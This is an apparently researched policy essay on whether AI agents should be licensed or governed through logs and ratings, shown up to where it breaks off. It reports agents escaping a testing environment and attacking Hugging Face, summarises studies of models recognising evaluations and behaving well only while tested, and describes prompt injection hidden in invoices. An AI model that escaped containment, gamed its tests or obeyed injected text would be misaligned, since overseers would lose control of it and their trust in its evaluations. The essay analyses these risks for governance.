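# Licensing versus logging and reputation as ways to govern AI agents

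## What AI agents do, and the tools for governing them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as paying a bill or sending a message, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for, and its provider is the company or person who builds or runs it and offers it to others. Agents now buy goods, negotiate, write code and keep accounts. Governing them means deciding which agents may act and what happens when they act badly. Licensing requires an agent or its provider to pass a check before the agent may operate. Logging and reputation systems let agents operate without that check, but record what they do, publish ratings and act on complaints. It is still unclear which approach protects people better, for which kinds of agent and with what drawbacks, and much of the evidence comes from older cases such as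 licensed occupations and online marketplaces.

Suppose a bakery hands its bills to a bookkeeping agent, which opens e-mailed invoices, matches each one to an order, enters it in the accounts and pays it from the bakery's bank account. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) describes a similar pilot by Visa and two billing-software firms, BILL and Billtrust, in which agents start and complete payments between businesses without human authentication. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the agents in the pilot pay invoices the buyer has approved. The bakery's agent also judges whether a bill is genuine.

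Agents still place few shopping orders. Ndidi Oteh, who heads the consultancy Accenture Song, put their share of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 below 1% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, gives a far smaller figure for Black Friday, about one order in 6,150. Growth is fast, but from almost nothing. Among shops that use Forter's fraud protection, agents' orders that week were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Agents are more widely used in bookkeeping. The software company Intuit told investors in its *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) that over 75% of customers of its Enterprise Suite, a product for more complex businesses, use its agents every month to keep their books current and automate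 transaction work. Small firms seem warier of letting AI make payments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) found them more interested in AI that tracks their bills than in AI that pays them.

### What the bakery cannot know

Before hiring an agent, the owner sees a listing, a price and perhaps an accuracy figure. BILL, for instance, advertised 92% accuracy in the early rollout of an agent that sorts receipts, but did not explain in its announcement what counted as an error, whose receipts were used, or whether the errors involved a few dollars or thousands. Buyers could rarely rely on outside checks either. In an index of 67 agents compiled by the law professor Noam Kolt and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation (Kolt, 2025, *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*).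 Those figures are from early 2025, when the market was much younger.

The owner can see payments leave the account, but not whether the agent compared a supplier's new bank details with the old ones before paying. A payment to a fraudster looks the same in the books as a payment to the flour mill. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) uses the term "confident-wrong" for this sort of failure, in which a result is fluent and well-formed but incorrect, with no sign of doubt. Delegation makes the problem worse. If the bookkeeping agent passes work down a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, and any one mistake spoils the result, the chain is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), assuming their errors are independent.

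Economists have named the problems that these two gaps can cause, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies both concepts to AI. Adverse selection is when bad providers crowd out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart before hiring. Moral hazard is when a capable provider behaves badly because the buyer cannot see what it does once hired.

### Adverse selection and the used-car market

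The standard account of adverse selection, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), uses the example of used cars, where sellers know whether a car is good and buyers don't. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Akerlof's, that half the cars are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $7,500 to its owner. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars want at least $7,500, so they keep them. Buyers work out that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000 or less. No good cars are sold, even though each sale would have produced $2,500 of benefit for the buyer and seller to share.

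In Akerlof's own model, the market collapses completely, even though every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. Quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2; an owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, and so won't pay p for it. As a result, no car sells at any price.

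Two features of this argument matter for agents. The first is that a filter can work without being perfect. In the example with dollar figures, good cars stay on the market if they make up more than about 58% of those for sale. An inspection that kept out half the lemons would leave two good cars for every bad one, raising the average value to $8,000 and bringing owners of good cars back. But if the inspection cost each seller more than $500, those owners would still stay away. Much of the dispute over licensing is about how many bad providers a test removes and how much it costs the good ones.

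The other feature is that the trouble comes from unequal knowledge. Akerlof noted that trade goes ahead when buyers and sellers share the same rough estimate of a car's quality. Mittal argues that directories of agents are a lemons market, because a careful provider and a boastful one can publish the same listing, though only the careful one has worked to make its agent reliable. That holds if providers know how good their agents are, as some surely do from private testing. But a provider that has never measured its agent's error rate is guessing, just as the bakery is. In that case, the problem is unpleasant surprises for both of them, rather than good providers leaving the market.

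Mittal's case is theoretical. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers behave in an experiment with people. In each round of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants either decided for themselves or delegated to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. With no information about quality, they underused AI when lemons were few, relied on it too much when lemons were common, and learned little over ten rounds. Showing an accuracy score for each system helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Yet in the market with the most lemons, even people with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost roughly 20% compared with full delegation. The experimenters set the mix of good and bad systems, so the study cannot show whether good sellers leave. It does cast doubt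 on the car example's assumption that buyers know the average value and pay exactly that.

### Moral hazard

Suppose the bakery chooses a good agent. Six months later, the provider moves it to a cheaper model or drops the step that looks for duplicate invoices, without changing the listing or the price. A test before the hire could not have caught this, because the agent was still good then.

Mittal compares g, what a provider gains from claiming more than it delivers, with c, what it costs the provider to keep up the claim through tests and repeated dealings. Honesty is more profitable when c is larger than g. Suppose a provider saves $5 a month on each of 10,000 customers by dropping the duplicate check, for a total of $50,000 a month. If the chance that anybody notices is one in ten, that month's cheating is worthwhile unless the provider expects to lose more than $500,000 when caught.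 A regulator or a platform can raise the chance of detection through logs, or raise the loss through fines and lost customers.

### The tools

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers as institutions that counteract hidden quality. The following could serve the same purpose for AI agents.

| Tool | What it is | Can an agent operate without it? | Problem it mainly addresses |
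|---|---|---|---|
| License | Permission to act, which an authority gives beforehand and only to those who meet a standard | No; acting without it is illegal or impossible | Adverse selection, and moral hazard too if the authority can revoke it |
| Registration | A name and a responsible party on a list, with no test of quality | Depends on whether a rule requires it | Neither alone; it gives complaints and ratings someone to attach to |
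| Certification | A mark of quality that a provider earns by passing a test | Yes | Adverse selection |
| Log | A record of an agent's actions, kept so that others can check them later | Yes, unless a rule requires one | Moral hazard |
| Reputation system | A way of collecting reports on past conduct and showing them to people choosing whom to deal with | Yes | Both, once there is a history to report |
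| Complaint handling | Receiving reports of harm, investigating them, and compensating or punishing | Yes | Moral hazard |

A license differs from other governance tools because it excludes those who don't hold one. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a commentary by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), starts from this point and adds that a license also imposes duties. When the English Parliament began licensing alehouses in 1552 to control disorder inside them, it made publicans responsible for their customers' behavior. A license with such duties continues to constrain the holder after it is granted, provided that someone checks on the holder and can revoke it.

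A governance tool's name is a poor guide to its type. The same commentary gives the example of the Tickle Me Elmo doll, which had to meet FCC standards because its electronics gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC calls the seal on such devices "certification", but because the maker had to meet the standard, it is closer to a license for a product in the table's terms.

Some arrangements are close to the border between registration and licensing. For example, a law might require every provider of a payment agent to join a public list that accepts all applicants. This is registration, even though operating unlisted is illegal, because providers don't have to meet a standard to join, and a customer learns nothing about a provider's quality from finding it on the list. It would become licensing if the registrar could refuse or remove providers for failing to meet a standard.

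A private platform that admits only agents it has approved is harder to classify. No law is involved, but an unapproved agent cannot act on the platform at all, so there the approval is a license. How much that matters depends on how easily agents can avoid needing approval. Forter's data give some idea of this for shopping. In the last full week of November 2026, 20% of agents' orders went through special protocols in which the shop hands the agent its checkout. The other 80% went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a customer would. Approval that covers only the protocols would not affect most of those orders. But if every bank refused payments from unapproved agents, the bakery's agent would need the banks' approval as surely as it would need a license required by law.

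A voluntary safety mark is certification as long as firms can still use agents without it. If insurers refuse to cover any firm whose agent lacks the mark, the mark may become a license in practice, even though no legislature voted to require it.

### The model, the agent, the provider and the principal

Each of these tools has to apply to something specific, and "the AI" is too vague. The bakery's arrangement has at least four parts: the model, the running agent, the provider, and the bakery itself, which is the principal. Another company may have trained the model, which also runs inside thousands of unrelated products. The running agent is the model together with its instructions, its memory, and its access to the bakery's mailbox and bank account.

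*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the model from the agent, a term it reserves for the coordinating software around the model. To handle a request, the agent passes the desired outcome to the model, which returns text and suggested tool calls. The agent then accepts or rejects the suggestions and runs the tools. The paper holds whoever receives an input responsible for accepting it, so if the model proposes paying a forged invoice, the agent that forwards the payment to the bank is partly at fault.

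What a tool can achieve depends on whether it targets the model, the running agent, the provider or the principal. Testing a model covers every product that uses it, but doesn't reveal whether the bakery's agent may spend $500 or $50,000. Logging and emergency shutdown should target the running agent. Fines and lawsuits have to target the provider or the principal, since they have money and legal standing. This fits US agency law, the rules on people who act for others, which currently treats computer programs as instruments of the persons who use them, according to the legal summary that Kolt quotes. The principal can also create risks that no check on the provider would find, such as when a bakery gives its agent unlimited authority to make payments.

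### How agents differ from human workers

Kolt doubts that the methods societies have long used to license and rate people will transfer well to AI agents. Pay and bonuses may not change how an agent goes about a task, supervisors may not keep up with its speed and scale, and it is unclear what a fine or social disapproval would mean for software. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that incentives and penalties are the wrong instruments for software, but are more optimistic about controlling it by other means. An agent acts on the outside world largely through APIs, the fixed interfaces by which one program makes requests of another, and whoever runs the interface decides which requests go through. A bank can reject every payment over $2,000 from the bakery's agent, whereas no employer has that kind of control over a human bookkeeper. The control is weaker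 where an agent works through ordinary web pages, as most shopping agents on Forter's network now do.

One test of an AI agent can stand for all its identical copies, whereas an examiner has to test every new accountant, so agents need less testing per transaction. But a flaw also repeats in every copy. An agent that misreads a certain invoice layout misreads it at every customer on the same day, while a careless bookkeeper harms one employer at a time. Using a second agent as a check may not help much, because, as Mittal points out, agents that share training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs.

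AI agents can also change faster than licensed professionals. An accountant changes little in the months after passing an exam, but a provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the test result then describes software that is no longer in use. Mittal proposes letting old evidence expire whenever the version changes. This is sensible, but it depends on the provider announcing the change.

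An agent's share of orders can also change faster than any licensing board is used to. Forter first detected Muse, a personal agent from Meta, in the week of September 21, 2026. Nine weeks later, Muse was placing 53% of all agent orders on Forter's network. Thousands of copies of an agent produce a track record quickly, so ratings could in principle become informative within days, but mistakes accumulate just as fast.

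Finally, an AI agent's name is easy to change. A struck-off doctor can still be identified by face and medical degree, but the provider of a disgraced bookkeeping agent can relist the same software under a new name the same afternoon. Economists call this whitewashing, and it means the bakery will see a newcomer with a clean record.

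## Licensing AI agents: proposals and the case for them

A licensing authority could stop a provider from relisting a bookkeeping agent with a bad record under a new name, provided the authority knows who is behind each application. So it matters who holds the license. If the bakery that uses the agent holds it, the authority can find the person who gave the agent access to the bank account. A license held by the provider would cover all of its customers with one decision. A license on the underlying model would cover more products, but the company that trained the model may not know that the bookkeeping agent exists.

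The authority must also decide what to check. Proof of identity makes whitewashing harder but provides no information about the agent. Giving the agent a thousand invoices, fifty of them forged, would test its competence at spotting forgeries. A separate test of conduct would be needed to check whether it would forward the bakery's customer list to a stranger who asked for it by email. The requirements may also differ by action. Reading invoices might need no license, while paying them might need one that covers payments up to $2,000.

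A license could expire on a fixed date or whenever the software changes, and somebody must be able to withdraw it sooner. Because every copy of an agent has the same flaws, the regulator would need the power to suspend them all at once, before hearing the provider's appeal.

### The proposals

In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell proposes requiring a license for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move assets, but not for those that fill in forms or help debug code. A body modeled on Visa, nicknamed BISA, would issue the licenses. An agent's owner would prove to BISA that they are a legal person, much as people do when opening a bank account, and would then be responsible for what the agent does. Sellers would have to check that an agent's license is valid before dealing with it. BISA could revoke the license of anyone who used an agent for fraud, and would shut down agents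 that had been hacked. A company with 100,000 agents would need a corporate license only for some of them, such as those that handle high-value transactions or negotiate with outsiders.

This is a license because an agent cannot transact without it, but the owner, not the agent, has to meet the standard. An agent that pays forged invoices would still qualify if its owner had proper identification.

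The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) recommended that Congress create an "Autonomy Passport" for agents with advanced capabilities such as handling money, controlling devices or running code. Before releasing such an agent, a company would enter it in a federal system, stating what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it, and whom to contact in an emergency. Despite its name, the passport would be a form of registration rather than a license, because the company would have to report its tests but not reach any particular score.

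Other parts of the plan are stricter. Highly capable agents could take only pre-approved actions, and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could quickly suspend an agent that caused trouble. A qualified person would have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. If a regulator rather than the company decided which actions to pre-approve, the plan would amount to a license for those actions.

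U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. It is mainly a competition bill, which would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to open an interface to whatever agents their users choose. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using that interface. The FTC could let providers attest to their own compliance, and it or an independent certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether the agent may operate during the evaluation, though self-attestation would have little purpose if it could not.

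Registered agents would have duties that no contract could waive. They would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense, keep records, and pass authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. The FTC could deregister a provider for violations, and platforms could refuse agents whose providers had not registered. The scheme is therefore a hybrid in which entry resembles registration, but a provider that falls below the standard can lose its access, as a license holder can.

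Warner formally introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21, and it went to the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Other AI bills have made little progress this session, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The White House has been wary of licensing. According to a Hoover Institution paper, its June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly ruled out any reading of it as authorizing mandatory licensing.

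Estonia has moved faster with a more modest idea. In June 2026 its government announced personal ID numbers for agents, so that people would not have to hand over their whole digital identity to software acting for them (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). The plan extends Estonia's existing systems for identity and delegated authority and gives agents no legal personhood, as Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation*, correcting some newspapers that took it to mean legal rights for machines. A person would register an "agent code" linked to their own name, and authorities could look up whom an agent acts for.

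Before the plan reached the cabinet, Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*). Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that to be secure, an agent would need not just a code but a way to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person does with a national ID card. Otherwise, Ansper warned, people who gave a weakly protected agent broad authority could make the whole system less secure. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. By then, the government had narrowed the plan, which originally let people and companies register several agents, to one agent per individual. The cabinet approved the bill on November 12 (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*), but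 a government bill still needs a vote in parliament.

Delaware proposes something closer to a license, but for forming a company that an agent would manage day to day. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes this "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which could own property, take on debts and be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or another company, would have to supply enough capital but would not be liable for its debts beyond that, except in cases such as fraud. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which AICs to admit to a supervised trial. Officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorization or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial excludes banking and ends after 30 months, the only firm end date in any of these plans.

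Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the framework's development, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Delaware secretary of state, who would sit on the committee. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the plan's promoters and overseers overlap. This overlap doesn't make the safeguards worthless, but an applicant competing with Norm Ai might reasonably want a more independent committee.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes voluntary registration with three tiers. The lowest tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The middle tier adds legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive for providers to join. The top tier requires the registrant to post a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes losses, and to agree in advance on how to settle disputes. A bond shows that someone can pay for damage, but the agent may still be likely to cause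 it. The bond could nonetheless screen out some risky agents if the guarantor charges more to cover them.

| Proposal | What happens before entry | Can an agent act without it? | Type | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bovell's transaction license | Owner proves identity | Not in transactions | License based on the owner's identity | Essay |
| Autonomy Passport | Company files details and test methods | Not if it has the listed capabilities | Registration, with powers to suspend | Recommendation to Congress, May 2025 |
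| AI AGENT Act | Provider registers, possibly by self-attestation | Yes, outside the platforms' special interface | Hybrid | Bill in Senate committee |
| Estonia's agent code | Individual links an agent to their name | Yes | Registration | Cabinet approved the bill in November 2026 |
| Delaware's AIC | Committee admits it; member supplies capital | Yes, but not as its own legal entity | License for a type of company | Framework in development as of July 2026 |
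| Werbach's registry | Identifier at the lowest tier, bond at the highest | Yes | Voluntary registration | Academic article |

None of the six proposals clearly requires an agent to pass a test of competence or conduct before it acts, which is what most people would expect of a license. They are better at establishing who is responsible than at keeping bad agents out. The argument for an entry test depends on five claims, each of which has to hold for the kind of agent in question.

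### Some harms cannot be undone

Ratings and complaints identify a bad agent only after it has caused harm. That may be enough in one of Davis Wright Tremaine's examples, in which a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The user can usually cancel, complain or ask for a refund. It isn't enough when an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, because no penalty can make them private again. The Center for AI Policy has worse cases in mind, such as an agent that disables a main power line.

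Agents have already caused large-scale harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation organization METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack, and that about 700 had carried it out. A complaints office would have been far too slow to prevent this, and a license required at release would have come too late because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Preventing a repeat requires rules on how companies run their tests, which Warner has proposed in a separate bill.

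Many harms are permanent only because the action takes effect at once. A bank could hold the first payment to any new account for a day and ask the bakery's owner to confirm it. This would protect against a forged invoice whether the bookkeeper is a licensed agent, an unlicensed agent or a human, and nobody would have to examine the software. Other harms can be compensated with money, if the provider has enough. A provider with $200,000 in assets that causes $5 million in losses can pay only 4% of them, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Delaware's capital requirement and Werbach's bond address this problem without requiring a test.

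That leaves licensing to cover harm that a delay cannot prevent and money cannot repair. Only a small share of what agents do risks such harm, but that share includes the gravest cases. Deciding which agents need a license is awkward, though. The Center for AI Policy's list of advanced capabilities includes running code, which covers almost every programming agent, whereas Bovell exempts agents that help debug code.

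### A test can pick out dangerous agents

A driving test can show that a candidate knows how to park, because the candidate cannot fake that skill, even if they drive more carefully than usual. Tests can show an AI agent's competence for the same reason. Tests of its conduct, however, depend on the agent behaving as it would in real use, which is in doubt if the underlying model can tell that it is being tested.

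Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to sort them. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. OpenAI's models improved from 0.78 to 0.83 over three releases. Anthropic's improved from 0.76 to 0.89, though that comparison is also between a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a much larger one, Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these, and if the trend has continued, they are better at recognizing tests.

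The result depends on the method. Models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a careless researcher could mistake a reaction to writing style for recognition of tests. Li and colleagues adjusted for this. They also found that asking every model the same fixed questions understated by up to 0.08 how well some could recognize tests. A regulator that used such questions might think its tests were better disguised than they were.

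Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. The evidence on those questions is patchier. They cite Apollo Research's tests for scheming, meaning covert action against the people in charge, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with downloadable weights and found that a simple classifier reading their internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. In several other studies that Li and colleagues review, researchers altered this internal signal and the models' safety-related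 behavior changed. This is the most worrying finding for a licensing authority because it suggests that recognizing a test can change the behavior the test is meant to measure.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 agents apply for a license, 50 of them dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous agents but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It blocks 40 dangerous agents and 95 safe ones, so the dangerous share falls from 5% of applicants to 1.2% of license holders (10 of 865). Now suppose half of the dangerous agents recognize the test and behave well until it is over. The test catches 80% of the other 25, so 30 dangerous agents get licenses. They make up 3.4% of license holders (30 of 885), nearly three times the earlier share, and the test still blocks 95 safe agents. Customers might also be less careful with the 30 dangerous agents because they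 are officially approved.

A regulator can respond by making tests harder to recognize. Li and colleagues' method also measures how easily models detect a particular test, so the regulator could discard the obvious ones. It could also replay a real month of the bakery's e-mail with a few forgeries added, or send an unannounced forged invoice to an agent already at work. Unannounced checks are probably the most trustworthy of these, but they take place after the agent has entered the market, so they suit inspection better than an entry exam.

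Even an honestly run test may measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbot models, while a control group used whatever they normally would. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. This was partly because users left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the answers they got.

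The models in that study date from 2024, and current ones may be better at drawing out missing details. Unlike a chatbot, an agent that pays a bill itself doesn't rely on the user to carry out its advice correctly, but it still relies on the user's instructions. If the bakery's owner never mentions that the flour mill changed banks last month, an agent with a perfect exam score may reject a genuine invoice. A license exam for agents would therefore need to test them with instructions from ordinary people, who tend to leave out details. This would make the exam slower and more expensive than running the software on a set of questions.

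### The tested agent stays the same

Under the AI AGENT Act, the FTC or a certifier would have up to 180 days to evaluate a registration. A provider that updates its agent every two weeks would release about a dozen new versions in that time, so the evaluators could end up approving software that no customer still uses. The bill has recognized certifiers repeat their assessments periodically but doesn't set the interval.

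Testing every version would close the gap, but the cost per customer depends heavily on the provider's size. If a full test costs $20,000, a provider with 26 updates a year pays $520,000. That is 52 cents per customer for a provider with a million customers and $520 per customer for one with a thousand. The smaller provider would probably go out of business or stop updating, which could leave known security holes open.

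A sensible compromise would be a short automatic test for every update and a full test for major changes, such as a new model or a new ability to make payments. Somebody would have to decide which changes are major, and the provider knows the most about them but also has the strongest reason to call them minor. A change to the wording of an agent's instructions that seems trivial to its programmers might also affect how the agent handles an unusual invoice, and nobody would know without testing it.

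An agent's behavior can change even if the provider doesn't modify it. The bakery may connect it to a second bank account, or its memory may fill up with old instructions. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a line in an invoice saying to send the payment elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the language models inside agents sometimes fail to separate such text from the user's instructions. Attackers develop new methods, so an agent that resisted every known attack in January may be vulnerable to a new one in March.

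Supporters of licensing can answer that the license should cover the provider's procedures as well as a particular version of the agent. The authority would examine how the provider tests updates, how quickly it fixes faults and whether it can shut down every copy. The AI AGENT Act moves in this direction by requiring providers to maintain reasonable measures to keep their agents compliant, and by allowing a pattern of violations to count against the provider. This is a good answer, but the license's value would then come less from the initial exam than from continuing supervision, which a government could also impose on registered providers without an exam.

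### Unlicensed agents can be kept out

Anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent built on a downloadable model without a regulator knowing. The AI AGENT Act counts a person who runs an agent for their own use as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC just as a large company would. That could produce an enormous number of filings. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) identifies volume and evasion as two of the main problems with registering AI systems. Licensing has both problems and also requires examining every applicant.

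Enforcement is easier at places that agents have to pass through. Bovell's airline must check an agent's license before selling it a ticket, and the bakery's agent cannot pay anyone without a bank. Guha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. If there are fewer laboratories able to make pathogens, or fewer suppliers of the raw materials, than open models, they may be the better point of control. For payments, banks are the obvious choice because they already verify their customers and there are far fewer banks than agents.

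This works only if the gatekeeper can tell that it is dealing with an agent. The AI AGENT Act would set up a separate entrance for agents, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. On Forter's network, most orders placed by agents already went through the ordinary pages of online shops. A platform could try to detect and block such agents, but would sometimes block people by mistake, including users of assistive software. The gatekeeper also has to know that a license belongs to the agent presenting it. Ansper's criticism of the Estonian code applies to licenses too. A number that anyone can copy doesn't keep anyone out, so a license needs a secure digital signature.

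Several of the proposals rely on rewards instead. Registration would bring access to large platforms under Warner's bill and limited liability under Werbach's plan, and an AIC's owner would not be liable for most of its debts. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a legal home in the United States, autonomous businesses will move offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They have an interest in the Delaware scheme, and they don't estimate how many businesses would leave. Still, rewards should attract ordinary companies that want customers and legal certainty, though they will do much less to attract fraudsters, who don't need limited liability if no one can find them.

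Licensing can be useful even if some agents evade it. Many people drive without a license, but driving tests still have some effect on who is on the road. Evasion does little damage if the unlicensed agents are mostly harmless hobby projects. But if they are mostly dangerous, licensing burdens honest providers while missing most of the agents it was meant to control. This is a reasonable concern in fraud and hacking, where the operator is already breaking the law.

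### The gain exceeds the cost of barring good entrants

The invented test shut out 95 safe agents in order to stop 40 dangerous ones. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each kind is worth. Let B be the harm that an average dangerous agent would do, C the loss to society from barring a safe one, and T the cost of each test. For 1,000 applicants, the license pays for itself when

40B > 95C + 1,000T.

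If a test costs $20,000 and a barred safe agent would have produced $100,000 in benefits, the right-hand side is $29.5 million, so each dangerous agent has to threaten at least $737,500 of harm to justify the test. If half of the dangerous agents recognize the test and pass it, it stops only 20 of them and the threshold doubles to $1.475 million. A shopping agent that occasionally orders the wrong shoes would fall far below that threshold, but an agent with access to hospital records or the power grid could exceed it within hours.

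B should include only the harm that logs, complaints, insurance and payment delays would not have prevented or remedied, which weakens the case for a license. But some dangerous providers may never apply because they expect to fail, and the sum leaves out the harm they would have done. Including it would strengthen the case. Some careful but small providers will also stay away because of the cost.

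Guha and colleagues doubt that the standards and institutions needed for licensing exist. They assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing by asking whether compliance is technically and institutionally feasible and whether it would reduce the harm in question. Feasibility is a problem for licensing because it is hard to write one standard that makes sense for every use of AI. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, adds that a licensing system might need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for testing products before sale, which would take months if not years to set up. Narrow licenses avoid some of this difficulty. Experts could probably agree on what a bookkeeping agent should do with a forged invoice sooner than they could agree on what makes a general-purpose model trustworthy. But each kind of work would then need its own standard,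 and there would be disputes over which one applies to an agent that both keeps the books and negotiates with suppliers.

Guha and colleagues also warn of two kinds of misalignment. One is a mismatch between a rule and the harm it targets. If the bakery's main danger is forged invoices, requiring better checks on new bank accounts may protect it more than licensing bookkeeping software. The other is a conflict between regulatory goals. A strict exam may keep out more of the dangerous agents but also leave the market to three or four companies.

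That second danger is the best-known objection to licensing. Stanford HAI warns that a license could burden smaller developers disproportionately, hinder useful safety research and concentrate market power in a few wealthy firms. Established companies can also try to shape the rules in their favor, which is known as regulatory capture. Guha and colleagues cite calls for AI licensing in 2023 from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from Microsoft, both of which could afford to comply more easily than a start-up. That advantage is a reason to be suspicious of any licensing exam that incumbents help to write, though it doesn't show that the calls were insincere. A large company may want licensing because it fears both its own products and its competitors.

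Good design can reduce the risk. The AI AGENT Act bars the FTC from recognizing a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. This rule is useful but easy to satisfy. A certifier with three big clients, each supplying a third of its revenue, would qualify but would still hesitate to fail any of them. The bill does more for small entrants by allowing self-attestation and by letting a provider appeal to the FTC when a platform rejects its agent on security grounds. Both provisions make entry easier, which reduces the harm from barring good agents but also lets more bad ones in.

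Guha and colleagues support their caution with an example from 2010, when the announcement of a synthetic life form raised fears of home-made bioweapons and prompted calls for urgent regulation. Those disasters did not happen, and amateur biologists turned out to be mostly beginners with a culture of openness. The comparison was more persuasive in 2024, before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents caused serious trouble without any human ordering it. It is still somewhat persuasive for everyday agents, whose failures are typically small and numerous. Nobody has yet measured how many bad everyday agents an entry test would stop or how many good ones it would discourage. The nearest substitute is evidence from occupations that governments have licensed for decades.

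## Does occupational licensing raise quality?

About 22% of employed Americans hold a government-issued license to do their job, up from an estimated 5% in the 1950s, according to *US: New research shows fewer new professions being licensed*, a notice from CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators. States adopted licensing rules in different years and with different requirements, so economists can compare similar workers with and without a license. Most of these comparisons find higher prices and no measurable gain in quality, though there are exceptions, the clearest of which comes from childbirth a century ago.

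### The case for a minimum standard

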